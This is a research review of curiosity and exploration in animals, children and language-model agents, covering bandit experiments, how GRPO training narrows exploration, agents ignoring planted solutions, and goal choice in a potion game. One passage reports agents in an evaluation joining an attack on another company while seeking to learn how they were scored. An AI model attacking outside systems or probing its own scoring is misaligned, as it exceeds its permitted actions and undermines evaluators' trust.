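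However, after pretraining, developers had further trained nearly all the models in these tests to follow instructions and often to reason at length. Later training can change how a model explores, as *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found for models trained on bandits, so the results don't isolate what pretraining contributes. In Guiomar and colleagues' comparison, "Base" means that a model had to answer with a single token, whatever its training, so the label doesn't identify models that had only pretraining.

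Few studies test models that have only been pretrained. *TextBandit* (2025) included one, Phi-2, which Microsoft released without instruction training. Phi-2 chose the best option 25% of the time, the lowest rate of the four models, but it was also the smallest, and Llama-3.1-8B reached only 32%. A more informative experiment would test one model on the same bandits before and after its later training.

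### Varied sampling and an improving model of the world

Even a model that explored bandits perfectly might not be curious. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore only "stochastically". Once training ends, the network is a fixed function from a context to a set of probabilities for what comes next. Developers can make its output more random, generate many answers or have it search through several lines of reasoning. This changes which outputs they get from the function, but the function itself learns nothing about the world. Amayuelas and colleagues would reserve the word "curious" for agents that meet certain commitments:

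1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Those predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement remains available after the observations have dropped out of the context.
5. The agent chooses for itself what to investigate.

The first four define curiosity about a topic that somebody has assigned, and the fifth is needed only for open-ended curiosity.

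Their example is an agent that investigates a new material. A stochastic agent generates a variety of hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent works out what each experiment would show under each hypothesis and runs the one it expects to learn the most from. If there are eight equally likely hypotheses and each experiment rules out half of those remaining, the curious agent finds the right one in three experiments. Testing the hypotheses one at a time takes more than four on average.

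An agent whose only goal was to finish the task would also choose the most informative experiment, so the example doesn't distinguish curiosity from a calculation of the value of information. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a better behavioural test for the third commitment. Among actions about equally useful for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and it should lose this preference when researchers remove its internal reward for learning. This comes close to testing the middle claim, that successful agents seek information through a drive.

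A language model's predictions about its environment can become more accurate as observations accumulate in its context, even though its weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this learning can meet the first two commitments. They argue that it doesn't by itself meet the third, because the agent doesn't choose actions in order to learn from them, or the fourth, because the improvement is lost when the context ends. They leave open whether some computation within the context could amount to an improving model of the environment.

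Laskin and colleagues' transformer strengthens this reply. Its connections were fixed, yet it had learned to imitate an algorithm that favours options because they are uncertain, which looks much like the third commitment. The fourth commitment also seems too strict as a condition for curiosity. The monkeys that gave up juice for early news about a drink gained nothing lasting, because the news was out of date as soon as the drink arrived. An agent could want to know something and later forget it, although lasting memory makes curiosity more useful.

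### Curious talk and curious conduct

Chatbot users mostly encounter curiosity as a style of conversation. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) classified the questions that assistants asked in four public collections of conversations, one of which contains answers written by people playing the assistant. A question counted as curious if, for example, it sought an explanation or invited the user to examine an assumption, but not if it asked which format the user preferred or offered to continue. Between 17% and 28% of the questions were curious, depending on the collection.

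Users tended to respond to curious questions with more exploratory replies. In one collection, their replies were also about 11 words longer, after adjusting for differences in the earlier conversation. Borah and colleagues say they make no claim about an inner state. They categorize questions by what they invite the user to do, so a question can count as curious even if the asker already knows the answer, as when a teacher asks "What assumptions are you making?"

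Some developers deliberately train for this style. Anthropic said in 2024 that it trains its Claude models to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. By Anthropic's account, a model wrote several answers to a message, ranked them by how well they fitted the intended character and then learned from the rankings. This rewards answers that sound curious, but it may or may not make the model investigate more during a task.

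A language model's statements about its own curiosity are hard to interpret. A model that says it finds a question fascinating may be reporting something about how it works, but it would probably say the same if it had only learned which answers ranked highly. Pretraining alone could produce such statements, since people often write that they are curious. Self-reports would be better evidence if they predicted behavior, for example if a model that claimed more interest in a topic gave up more reward to learn about it.

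Language models can act much less curious than they sound. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions in plain view in the computer environments where agents were working. In everyday email and calendar tasks, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". An agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b saw that text in 98% of attempts and used the command in 0.5%. In terminal tasks, agents based on three models came across a file containing the solution in about 80% of attempts and opened or ran it in 37 to 50%.

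These agents passed up useful information, so the result counts against both the weak claim and the middle one, at least for these models, all released in 2025. More reasoning helped in the terminal tasks, where the rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 11% at its lowest reasoning setting to 37% at its highest. Some agents may have left the solutions alone because their training discourages cheating, but that wouldn't easily explain why, on a set of programming tasks, agents were less likely to open a solution they had found when they also had a special tool for editing files. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the tool prompted a familiar routine in which the agents started editing without looking around first.

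## What training on task success does to exploration in language models

After pretraining, developers train language models on tasks and reward them for success. An agent that reads "returns the complete solution to this task" and moves on may have learned that habit during this training. The training rewards finding things out only when that raises the agent's success rate, so it could make a model explore more or less, depending on the task.

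### How GRPO compares attempts

In a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and the method scores each attempt against the rest of the group. If $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, its score, called the advantage, is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then makes everything the model did in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

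Suppose a model attempts a household task eight times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It acts directly in four attempts and succeeds in three. In the other four it looks around first and succeeds in two, perhaps because it ran out of steps in the two that failed. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +0.77 for each success and about −1.29 for each failure.

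| First move | Successes | Failures | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting directly | 3 | 1 | +1.03 |
| Exploring | 2 | 2 | −1.03 |

Training therefore pushes the model towards acting directly, even though exploring worked half the time and nobody intended to discourage it. In a single group this push could be due to chance, but chance differences average out over many groups.

The signs would reverse if exploring succeeded more often than acting directly, for instance because the objects were in unusual places. Only success within the same attempt counts, so the agent gets no credit for discovering something that would help with its next task if the next attempt starts from scratch. If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

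### How later attempts become more alike

The entropy of a model's output measures how evenly it spreads probability over what it might do next. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive how training changes it. For small updates, and with a simplifying assumption about how actions affect one another,

$$\Delta H\;\propto\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a)\,\pi(a)\big]$$

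where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ and $L(a)$ is how far its log-probability lies above the average. Rewarding an action that the model already favours lowers entropy, and rewarding an unlikely one raises it. A pretrained model often favours actions that work, so entropy tends to fall.

GRPO can reinforce exploration only when the model tries it. If the model explores in half of its attempts, a group of eight will almost always include an exploring attempt. If it explores in 10% of them, 43% of groups will include none, and this rises to 92% of groups if it explores in 1%. At that rate, training would be slow to increase exploration even if exploring had become worthwhile.

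According to Petrenko and colleagues, training on task success usually produces a model that succeeds more often on its first attempt but gains less from having many attempts. In their experiments, training runs that lost entropy early ended with significantly lower accuracy. Part of the loss can come from common training software, which rounds the model's outputs to 16 bits and so makes it harder for training to promote unlikely actions.

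Entropy doesn't have to fall during training, and a fall isn't always harmful. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that performance can keep improving without entropy falling, while *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes performance rising as entropy decreases. Entropy is also a poor measure of curiosity, since an agent that typed random commands would have high entropy.

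An experiment by Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, suggests that an agent also needs to learn to predict how its environment will respond. They first trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate recorded terminal sessions, and then applied GRPO. When the imitation covered only the commands, as it normally does, GRPO raised the share of tasks the model solved on one attempt from 9.2% to 12.3%, but the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 24.7% to 23.6%. When the model had also learned to predict what the terminal would print, GRPO raised the 16-attempt figure from 22.5% to 27.0%.

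The gap between 27.0% and 23.6% is a little under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. But when Zhang and colleagues made a conventionally prepared model's output more random, to match the entropy of the other kind, the model solved no additional tasks. Expecting consequences seems to have helped in a way that extra randomness didn't, which supports the distinction Amayuelas and colleagues draw between varied sampling and curiosity.

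### Agents told to explore freely

The most direct test of what task training does to exploration comes from Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *Look Before You Leap*. They gave agents no task and put them in three text-based worlds: a household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and a crafting game (TextCraft). In the prompt, they called the model a curious agent and told it to understand the environment through systematic exploration. The model had up to 100 steps but could stop earlier.

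To score the agents, the researchers extracted a list of places, objects and possible actions from each world's underlying program. Coverage is the percentage of this list that an agent found or successfully tried. An object counted only if it appeared after the agent had interacted with something or examined it. These are the scores, including those of two Qwen models before and after GRPO on ordinary tasks:

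| Model | Household | Science | Crafting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3 | 32.1 | 15.2 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 11.2 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5 | 29.3 | 20.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 32.8 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3 | 38.7 | 57.6 | 49.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 82.5 | 89.5 |

Both Qwen models covered less of their environments after training, although Qwen3-4B barely changed in the household. This was often because they stopped sooner. In the science world, Qwen2.5-7B took 7 steps after training instead of 63. In one bedroom, a task-trained model's only action was to declare itself done.

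Because the prompt asked for exploration, these scores partly measure how well models follow instructions. A model trained on hundreds of goals may be unable to choose what to do without one, which isn't quite the same as losing interest in its surroundings. Claude Opus 4.5's high score has the same limitation, but it shows that a large commercial model can explore thoroughly when asked. Developers commonly train such models on task success too, so that training doesn't necessarily leave a model unable to explore.

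Broader coverage doesn't always produce more useful notes, either. Ye and colleagues gave each explorer's notes to an untrained Qwen3-4B, which then attempted tasks in the same worlds. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points, and notes from GPT-4.1 raised it by 2.0. The untrained model's own notes lowered the rate by 2.2 points, while notes from the task-trained Qwen3-4B lowered it by only 0.8, despite their narrower coverage.

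The researchers then let the model explore freely in one of every six training attempts and rewarded it for coverage. With this training, Qwen3-4B succeeded at 77.2% of tasks on average, compared with 73.9% after task training alone. When given time to explore beforehand, the model that had practised exploring succeeded at 79.5% and the other at 73.5%, so only the former benefited. It also got stuck less. In failed attempts, the rate of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%, and the model recovered from errors 20% of the time instead of never.

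Too much exploration training reduced task success. On household tasks, a model that spent five of every six training attempts exploring succeeded 79.5% of the time when it acted directly, compared with 84.6% for a model trained only on tasks.

Task training may reduce exploration partly because it makes exploration unnecessary. If mugs are usually on the counter during training, for example, the model can store that fact in its weights and doesn't need to look. When Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed which containers had to be opened first and added decoys, the task-trained model's success rate dropped substantially, more than that of the model with exploration training.

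The coverage reward is also not a curiosity drive in the sense used here, because the researchers decided beforehand what was worth finding. The reward comes from their list, which the agent can't see.

### Answers left in plain view

Engländer and colleagues planted solutions to test what an agent does with something useful that it wasn't looking for. Agents usually came across the solution, but used it in at most about half of runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and in fewer than 7% on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks, where a command would reveal the answer.

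On SWE-Bench, where agents fix real software bugs, adding a file editor to the same agent program cut the share of runs in which gpt-oss-120b used the planted file from 16% to 8%. The editor also raised success on the ordinary version of these tasks from 6% to 51%, so an agent can evidently get better at a job while becoming less likely to notice anything unexpected. Engländer and colleagues argue that the settings that most encourage curiosity also give the best performance on the ordinary tasks. That was true of the prompts they compared, but not of the editor.

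On Terminal-Bench, more reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more likely both to find the file and to use it once found. Among the runs in which the model found the file, the share in which it used the file rose from 18% at the lowest reasoning setting to 46% at the highest. In AppWorld, use stayed close to zero at every setting.

The researchers also fine-tuned copies of another model, either on a broad range of terminal tasks or only on AppWorld tasks. The narrowly trained copy solved 44% of AppWorld tasks on its first attempt, compared with 35% for the broadly trained copy. Given ten attempts, the broadly trained copy solved 69% and the narrowly trained copy about 66%. The broadly trained copy also used the planted answer at least once on about 42% of tasks, compared with fewer than 30% for the narrowly trained copy.

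This fine-tuning used imitation, not reinforcement learning. For each training task, gpt-oss-120b made five attempts, and the researchers kept only the shortest successful one. That probably discarded most of the exploration, much as the expert runs used to train Laskin and colleagues' transformer contained no searching for it to imitate. Engländer and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning strengthens the same habit, but they didn't test it. They tried three kinds of imitation training meant to make agents respond to surprises, such as files being removed partway through a task, but none increased the use of planted solutions.

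### Whether the agents were only being obedient

An agent that ignores a planted answer may be solving the task, as its user wanted. If so, its behaviour is weak evidence about its curiosity.

On Terminal-Bench this explanation mostly fails, because the prompt told agents that "you must investigate every file you discovered" before starting the task. In more than half of the runs in which gpt-oss-120b came across the solution file, it did not investigate the file. Suspicion of a trap doesn't explain this either. Engländer and colleagues used another model, GLM-4.7, to review what agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting. The review found no case of suspicion on any benchmark, and at most 5% of the agents that left the solution alone wrote that they preferred their own approach. Most never mentioned the solution. Renaming the file README.md, a file that agents routinely open, made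 no difference.

The objection is stronger for the other two benchmarks. The SWE-Bench prompt gave a sequence of steps for fixing the bug, and the AppWorld prompt included instructions to list the available commands but not to try each one. An agent that ignored the answer broke no instruction. The lack of a written reason for ignoring it doesn't settle whether the objection is right, because training could teach a model to pass over shortcuts without explaining why.

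Explicit instructions also inflate the Terminal-Bench figures. With a prompt that didn't mention exploring, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs, compared with 37% when told to investigate every file. The rate rose to 53% when the model was asked, at the moment of discovery, whether anything it had seen might be relevant, and to 95% when it was told to run the file. So the model could use the solution, but whether it did depended heavily on being told to. The 23% is the best estimate of how often this model uses the solution unprompted, and even that may not reflect curiosity, since the file was useful.

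### When training on success increases exploration

In small decision tasks, training on success can have the opposite effect. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models slot-machine games with ten levers and 50 choices. Before training, the smallest model, with two billion parameters, tried only 40% of the levers on average, and the larger ones tried 65%. All of them settled early on the best lever they had found.

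Reinforcement learning on the game's rewards led the smallest model to try a 12% larger share of the levers. This share fell during the first 10,000 updates and then rose, so a shorter experiment would have shown a decrease.

The way rewards accumulate can explain why the result differs from Ye's. The levers kept their payouts throughout a game, the prompt contained the recent history, and training credited each choice with the rewards that came after it. These are much the same conditions that Rentschler and Roberts identified for learned exploration. A good lever found on the third choice could therefore be useful for the next 47, whereas finding the mug in an ALFWorld task is useful only once.

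Training over repeated attempts at the same task should therefore favour exploration too, if the agent remembers its earlier attempts and training rewards its total number of successes. In the earlier example of the group of eight, acting directly succeeds 75% of the time on every attempt. Exploring first succeeds 50% of the time on the first attempt and always succeeds after that. Over two attempts, both strategies average 1.5 successes. Over three, exploring first averages 2.5 and acting directly averages 2.25. Schmied and colleagues cite one method of this general kind, by Kumar and colleagues (2024), which used reinforcement learning over several trials to teach a model to correct itself. It was designed to improve answers, so it isn't direct evidence about exploration.

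A model that can work out what to explore may still not explore it. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest Gemma 2 model, which they hadn't trained further, to calculate which lever the UCB algorithm would choose. It identified the right lever 87% of the time. In those cases, it still picked the best lever it had already tried 58% of the time, and the one it had just calculated only 21% of the time. This resembles the planted solutions, where agents had the information but didn't change what they did.

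Agents trained on success may be especially likely to seek information about how success is measured. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents involved in an attack on another company during a July evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by a desire to understand how they were scored. Knowing the scoring rule can help an agent score well, so the agents may have sought this information because it was useful, without having a curiosity drive.

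### Paying language models to be curious

Developers can also add a bonus for exploring. When Schmied and colleagues gave the model an extra point for each new lever it tried, coverage rose from 50% to 70%, and the model lost less reward overall. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds an entropy term to the advantage, because models tend to check their own work and try rare solutions where their output is less certain. This term rewards uncertain output whether or not the model learns anything.

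Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, worry that a novelty bonus would distract an agent from its task, so they penalize repetition instead. They subtract a fixed amount from the agent's reward whenever an observation exactly matches an earlier one in the same attempt. An agent that takes 30 steps and gets 12 distinct observations is penalized 18 times.

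In ALFWorld, most impossible actions produce the same reply, "Nothing happens." The first such reply in an attempt is new, so it isn't penalized, but each later one is, whichever action failed. The agent thus learns to avoid impossible actions in general, not only those it has already tried. Dupty and colleagues report higher success rates than recent alternatives in ALFWorld and in a simulated shop, with fewer invalid and repeated actions.

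This resembles boredom more than curiosity, since a new observation only lets the agent avoid a penalty. The penalty also discourages some sensible checks. An agent that reopens a drawer to confirm that nothing has changed is penalized for seeing the same text again, even though the confirmation may have been useful.

### How far the results extend to newer models

In October 2026, Dupty and colleagues reported repetitive loops like those Ye and colleagues had observed in ALFWorld, and several groups have found that training on success can make a model's attempts more alike. But much of this work uses small open models. The evidence that coverage falls after task training comes from two Qwen models with four and seven billion parameters. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the comparison on a leading commercial model, because they would need a copy from before its task training.

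The planted-solution results don't show a steady trend even within one family of models. GLM-4.7 used the solution in 50% of Terminal-Bench runs, up from 35% for the older GLM-4.5, but in AppWorld the rate fell from 2.5% for GLM-4.5 to 0.3% for GLM-4.7. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test on a model released in 2026. Models have improved quickly this year at ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the older rates may well understate what current agents notice. But the rates could still be accurate for agents doing routine work, where a familiar procedure usually succeeds.

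## Tests of curiosity that animals, children and AI agents can all take

The monkeys that gave up juice for early news and the language-model agents that ignored planted solutions took such different tests that nobody can say which were more curious. To compare them, researchers would need a test that an ape, a child and a computer program could all take. It would need five features:

- No instruction to explore. A subject that explores on request may only be obedient and skilful.
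- No payoff for the information. If finding out brings more food or points, a subject without a curiosity drive should do it too.
- A measurable cost. What a subject gives up shows how much it wants to know. A subject that looks for free may just have nothing better to do.
- Equal access to the scene. All subjects should perceive the same things and have the same actions available.
- A control for prior knowledge. A scene that is new to a child may be familiar to an adult, or to a model that has read about something similar.

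### Apes, parrots and children

Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2023), in *Comparative curiosity*, offered captive great apes a choice between a small reward they could see and a hidden one. A transparent cup covered half a grape, and an opaque cup always covered three halves. Children aged three to five made a similar choice, with stickers as rewards, and in one of the two child studies they got hints about finding the stickers. Most apes left the opaque cup alone until the experimenters had shown them three rewards under a different opaque cup. Children tended to try the opaque cup without such a demonstration.

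The apes had 16 choices before they saw the other cup. An ape that always took the transparent cup got 16 half grapes, and one that always took the opaque cup would have got 48. Trying the opaque cup once could lose an ape at most half a grape and might improve every later choice, so even an ape that cared only about grapes had a good reason to look. The apes' caution is therefore stronger evidence against the weak claim, that successful agents seek useful information, than against a curiosity drive. For the same reason, the test can't distinguish children who wanted to know what was under the cup from children who hoped for more stickers. In an interview with Feehly, in *Do Humans Have a More Curious Nature Than Our Ape Relatives?*, Sánchez-Amaro acknowledges that the opaque cup was always the better option. The article adds that the apes may have been more averse to risk.

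Chimpanzees seem more curious about other chimpanzees when those chimpanzees are interacting. Lewis, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions*, put two boxes with sliding doors in front of 27 chimpanzees at a sanctuary. A tablet in one box played a video of two chimpanzees interacting, and a tablet in the other played a similar video edited to show only one animal. In one-minute trials, the chimpanzees watched the interactions for 7.0 seconds on average and the solitary animals for 4.2. Children aged four to six watched videos of children in half-minute trials, averaging 14.0 seconds on the interactions and 9.7 on the solitary children.

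Lewis and colleagues then replaced one of the videos with a dispenser that released jackfruit seeds for chimpanzees or marbles for children. The children and the male chimpanzees gave up some of these rewards to watch an interaction. This is better evidence of curiosity than the cups provide, because what the subjects saw didn't affect how many seeds or marbles they could get. But the videos showed fights between animals the chimpanzees knew, and knowing who fights whom could help a chimpanzee later. They may also have enjoyed watching without wanting to learn anything.

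Another way to arouse curiosity is to make an object appear to do something impossible. In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-old infants objects that seemed to pass through a wall or float in the air. As Smith, Lambert and colleagues recount in *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children*, the infants tended to bang the objects that had seemed to pass through walls and drop the ones that had seemed to float. The infants seem to have been checking the particular thing that surprised them, although they didn't have to give anything up to do so. A general attraction to strange things would explain why they picked the objects up, but not why they handled them differently.

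This test is harder to run on animals, because experimenters usually have to train them with rewards. Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii trained chimpanzees and five-year-olds to stand a block upright for a reward, then gave them an identical-looking block that wouldn't stand. Only the children inspected the new block more closely. But the children also got no reward when the block fell over, so they may have been trying to get the reward back.

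Smith and colleagues solved this problem by giving the reward whether or not the mechanism worked. They trained 17 kea (parrots from New Zealand) and 31 three-year-olds to push a tool into a box, which tipped a tray and released a peanut or a sticker. In some trials the researchers secretly disconnected the mechanism, so the tray stayed where it was and an experimenter quickly delivered the reward by hand. After every trial, the subject was free to look into the side of the box for 30 seconds.

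Fifteen of the kea looked at least once, but they looked no more often when the mechanism had failed than when it had worked. Fifteen of the children looked, and they looked more often after a failure, but the evidence for this difference is weak. It was not significant over the whole 30 seconds (p = 0.084), but was in exploratory analyses, such as one limited to the time when the researcher was out of the room (p = 0.035).

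The kea may like peeking, since in an earlier experiment they kept looking into tubes after they had seen which one held the food. Alternatively, they may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the box. The children had also heard an explanation of how it worked, and all their working trials came before the failures, whereas the kea had one working trial and one failing trial in every session. Smith and colleagues recommend making it harder to peek in future experiments, to measure how much each animal wants to look.

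### Children and trained agents

*Exploring Exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and colleagues, 2020) proposed comparing children with reinforcement learning agents by putting both in the same three-dimensional mazes. Children used a controller that allowed the same four movements as the agents. The published results are preliminary and don't include a trained agent. Instead, the researchers compared children with depth-first search, a rule that follows each path to its end and then goes back to the most recent turning it hasn't tried.

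When the researchers told four- and five-year-olds to explore a maze freely, the least exploratory group saw about 22% of it and the most exploratory up to 71%. The children then had to find a sweet in a maze with the same layout, which took the least exploratory group an average of 95 steps and the most exploratory 66. The most exploratory children may have remembered the layout or been better with the controller. At junctions, children's choices agreed with depth-first search 90% of the time while exploring and 96% while looking for the sweet. They therefore explored quite systematically, although an adult had asked them to explore.

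In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues gave 85 children of the same age a virtual machine that lit up when the right blocks were on it. For some children, either of two blocks worked alone, while for others both were required. The children took 12 to 24 seconds on average to light it, depending on the condition, and then kept experimenting for more than two minutes. About two-thirds tried the same blocks in a different order, and nearly a fifth tested the machine with nothing on it.

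An ideal learner that considered only these two kinds of rule could identify the right one in about 3.5 tests. The children averaged between 9 and 15 tests, but many never collected enough evidence to identify the rule. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children were also considering other possibilities, such as that the order of the blocks mattered or that the machine was unreliable.

The children's persistence suggests curiosity, but the experimenters had asked them to figure out how the machine worked and, after the first success, asked, "is there something else you want to try?" The machine is still useful for testing curiosity because putting all three blocks on it turns on the light under either rule. As Kosoy and colleagues point out, an agent rewarded only for the light would do that every time and never explore. A player who takes a block off to see what happens is seeking information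 they don't need to turn on the light.

The version for AI models loses this advantage. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), models explore for as long as they need and then switch to an evaluation, where what they found out is useful. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that language-model agents reliably infer the rule that one block is enough but fail when the machine needs two, a bias that adults share and young children don't. A model might therefore stop testing because its prior knowledge already suggests an answer.

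In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or older play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and fight off attackers. The players watched a video about the controls but received no objective and saw no score. They could play for up to 20 minutes or leave earlier. The researchers recorded which of the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe, each player unlocked.

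Adults did better on average than agents trained with either of two intrinsic rewards, one for reaching unfamiliar situations and one for visiting a variety of situations. The agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar scores. An agent rewarded directly for achievements did better than the intrinsically rewarded agents on most measures.

These results don't show that people were more curious than the agents. 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had played Minecraft, so many already knew that wood can become a table and that a table helps make tools. The agents started without this knowledge, but they received a label for everything in view, while people had to interpret a picture. Achievements also measure mastery more than curiosity, so a player who spent 20 minutes watching how the animals moved would score low.

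People who unlocked more achievements also experienced more varied situations and had more control over what happened next, as measured by empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues found no such relationship with information gain. But collecting an object changes the player's inventory, which counts as a new situation, so some of the connection with variety follows from how the researchers measured it. Their measure of information gain also increases with any action the player hasn't tried before, even one that has no effect. The correlations are therefore weak evidence of what motivated the players.

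Choosing goals may matter as much as seeking information. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough for analysis, those who stated goals more often, such as wanting to get some stone, unlocked more achievements. Asking more questions made no clear difference. Ten children are too few to establish this, and children who already knew the game may have found it easier to name goals.

### A game in which players choose their own goals

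Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared the goals that people and language models choose for themselves in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. In an earlier experiment, 175 people played apprentice alchemists. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions to brew and then picked its ingredients in order. If the order was right, a flask filled with the potion; otherwise it stayed empty.

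Each potion needed either two or four ingredients from a set of four. That allows 12 possible recipes for a short potion and 24 for a long one, so a patient player could find any recipe by elimination. Some recipes contained clues to others. After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, players had 144 turns to brew whatever they liked. They then took a surprise test on all six recipes and on two new ones that they could work out from the rest. Players received no extra money or course credit for learning recipes.

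The researchers turned the game into text and ran it 50 times with each of five models, including Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. At each turn, the researchers repeated the rules and the record of earlier turns and asked the model which potion it would like to create. The table shows average results, including those of GPT-5.4, which played a different version of the game.

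| Player | Flasks filled in free play | Same potion as last turn | Variety of potions | Correct in surprise test (six original potions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 54% | 1.67 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 53% | 1.51 | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 93% | 0.12 | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 94% | 0.20 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 93% | 0.12 | 16% |
| Centaur | 26% | 35% | 1.41 | 17% |
| GPT-5.4, on the human interface | 27% | 84% | 0.30 | 18% |

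Variety is the entropy of a player's choices,

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{6}p_i\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of free turns spent on potion $i$. It is 0 for a player who always brews the same potion and 1.79 for one who divides the turns equally among all six.

GPT-5 and Qwen usually found the recipe for an easy potion and brewed it repeatedly. They filled more flasks than people did but learned little else. GPT-5 scored 22% on the test and Qwen scored 19%, while a player who knew only one of the six recipes would get 17%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the first potion on the list in every run and seldom found its recipe. Centaur switched potions more often than people did but also learned little.

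Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, choosing almost as wide a variety of potions as people did and learning nearly all the recipes. Its scores varied less between runs than people's did between individuals. On the two new potions, people averaged 15% and Gemini 9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Many people worked through the possible ingredients in the order they appeared on screen, so they had to remember only their last attempt. None of the models did this nearly as often. The models had less need to, because they could see a record of every attempt, but they didn't do it more when the researchers cut that record to as few as 12 turns.

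Other changes to the game barely changed the main result. When GPT-5 reasoned step by step, it filled 99% of its flasks and still repeated its last potion 98% of the time. Telling models to act like a student in a psychology experiment did little to make them choose as people do. Two other versions of the game replaced the potions, one with acrobatic moves and the other with nonsense words. Claude's success rate rose from 7% to 45% in the acrobatic version, but the model still repeated the same goal on 96% of turns.

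To check whether the text format was responsible, Molinaro and colleagues let GPT-5.4 operate a copy of the website that people had used, with the same instructions. It also mostly repeated itself, but unlike GPT-5, it often repeated recipes that didn't work. It differed from people on every measure except which screen position it preferred. Both the model and the interface had changed, so this check can't show how much the interface matters. GPT-5.4 may also have had trouble using the website. Still, the check shows that giving a model the same website isn't enough to make it choose goals as people do.

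Repeating one recipe, which Molinaro and colleagues call "reward hacking", is also a sensible way to fill flasks. Finding the recipe for a short potion by trying the 12 possibilities one by one takes 6.5 attempts on average. A player who then brewed only that potion would fill about 138 of the 144 flasks, whereas people filled about 58. If people cared about filling flasks, they gave up a lot of them to learn other recipes. But they may have tried other recipes because repeating one for over a hundred turns is boring, or because students in a psychology experiment might expect a test at the end. The models may have understood the task differently, since the prompt introduced it as a game "where you create potions".

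The potion game is therefore good evidence that most of these models choose goals differently from people, but weaker evidence that they are less curious. Gemini's results also make it risky to generalise about language models, and newer models could behave differently.

### Exploring in order to win

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives players unfamiliar games without stating the rules or the goal. Players have to act, watch what changes, and work out how the game works and what counts as winning. The score depends on which levels they complete and how many actions they take compared with people. Exploration isn't scored separately, so an action that reveals something raises the score only if it helps the player win sooner, and wasted actions lower it.

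People can solve all the games, but the best model when they were released scored only 0.5%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness, the program that presents the game to the model and manages its record of play. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing that record. The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing models. The gap also shows that equal access has to include equal help with memory. Similarly, GPT-4 could play slot machines well only when another program summarised its results.

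The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is strong evidence that models have become better at exploring when they need to. This fits the weak claim but doesn't show whether they have a curiosity drive, because the information they gather helps them win. An agent whose only goal was winning could get a perfect score, while one that stayed behind to find out what a harmless but unexplained object did would use up actions and lose points. To measure the inclination to explore, researchers would have to watch what an agent does once it has nothing left to win.

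### How the tests compare

This table shows which of the five features each test has. "Partly" means that a test has the feature for only some subjects, or that the researchers reduced a problem without removing it.

| Test | No instruction to explore | No payoff | Measurable cost | Equal access | Prior knowledge controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rewards under cups | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
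| Videos or rewards | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Impossible objects | Yes | Yes | No | Infants only | Partly |
| Disconnected mechanism | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Mazes | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Blocks and machine | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
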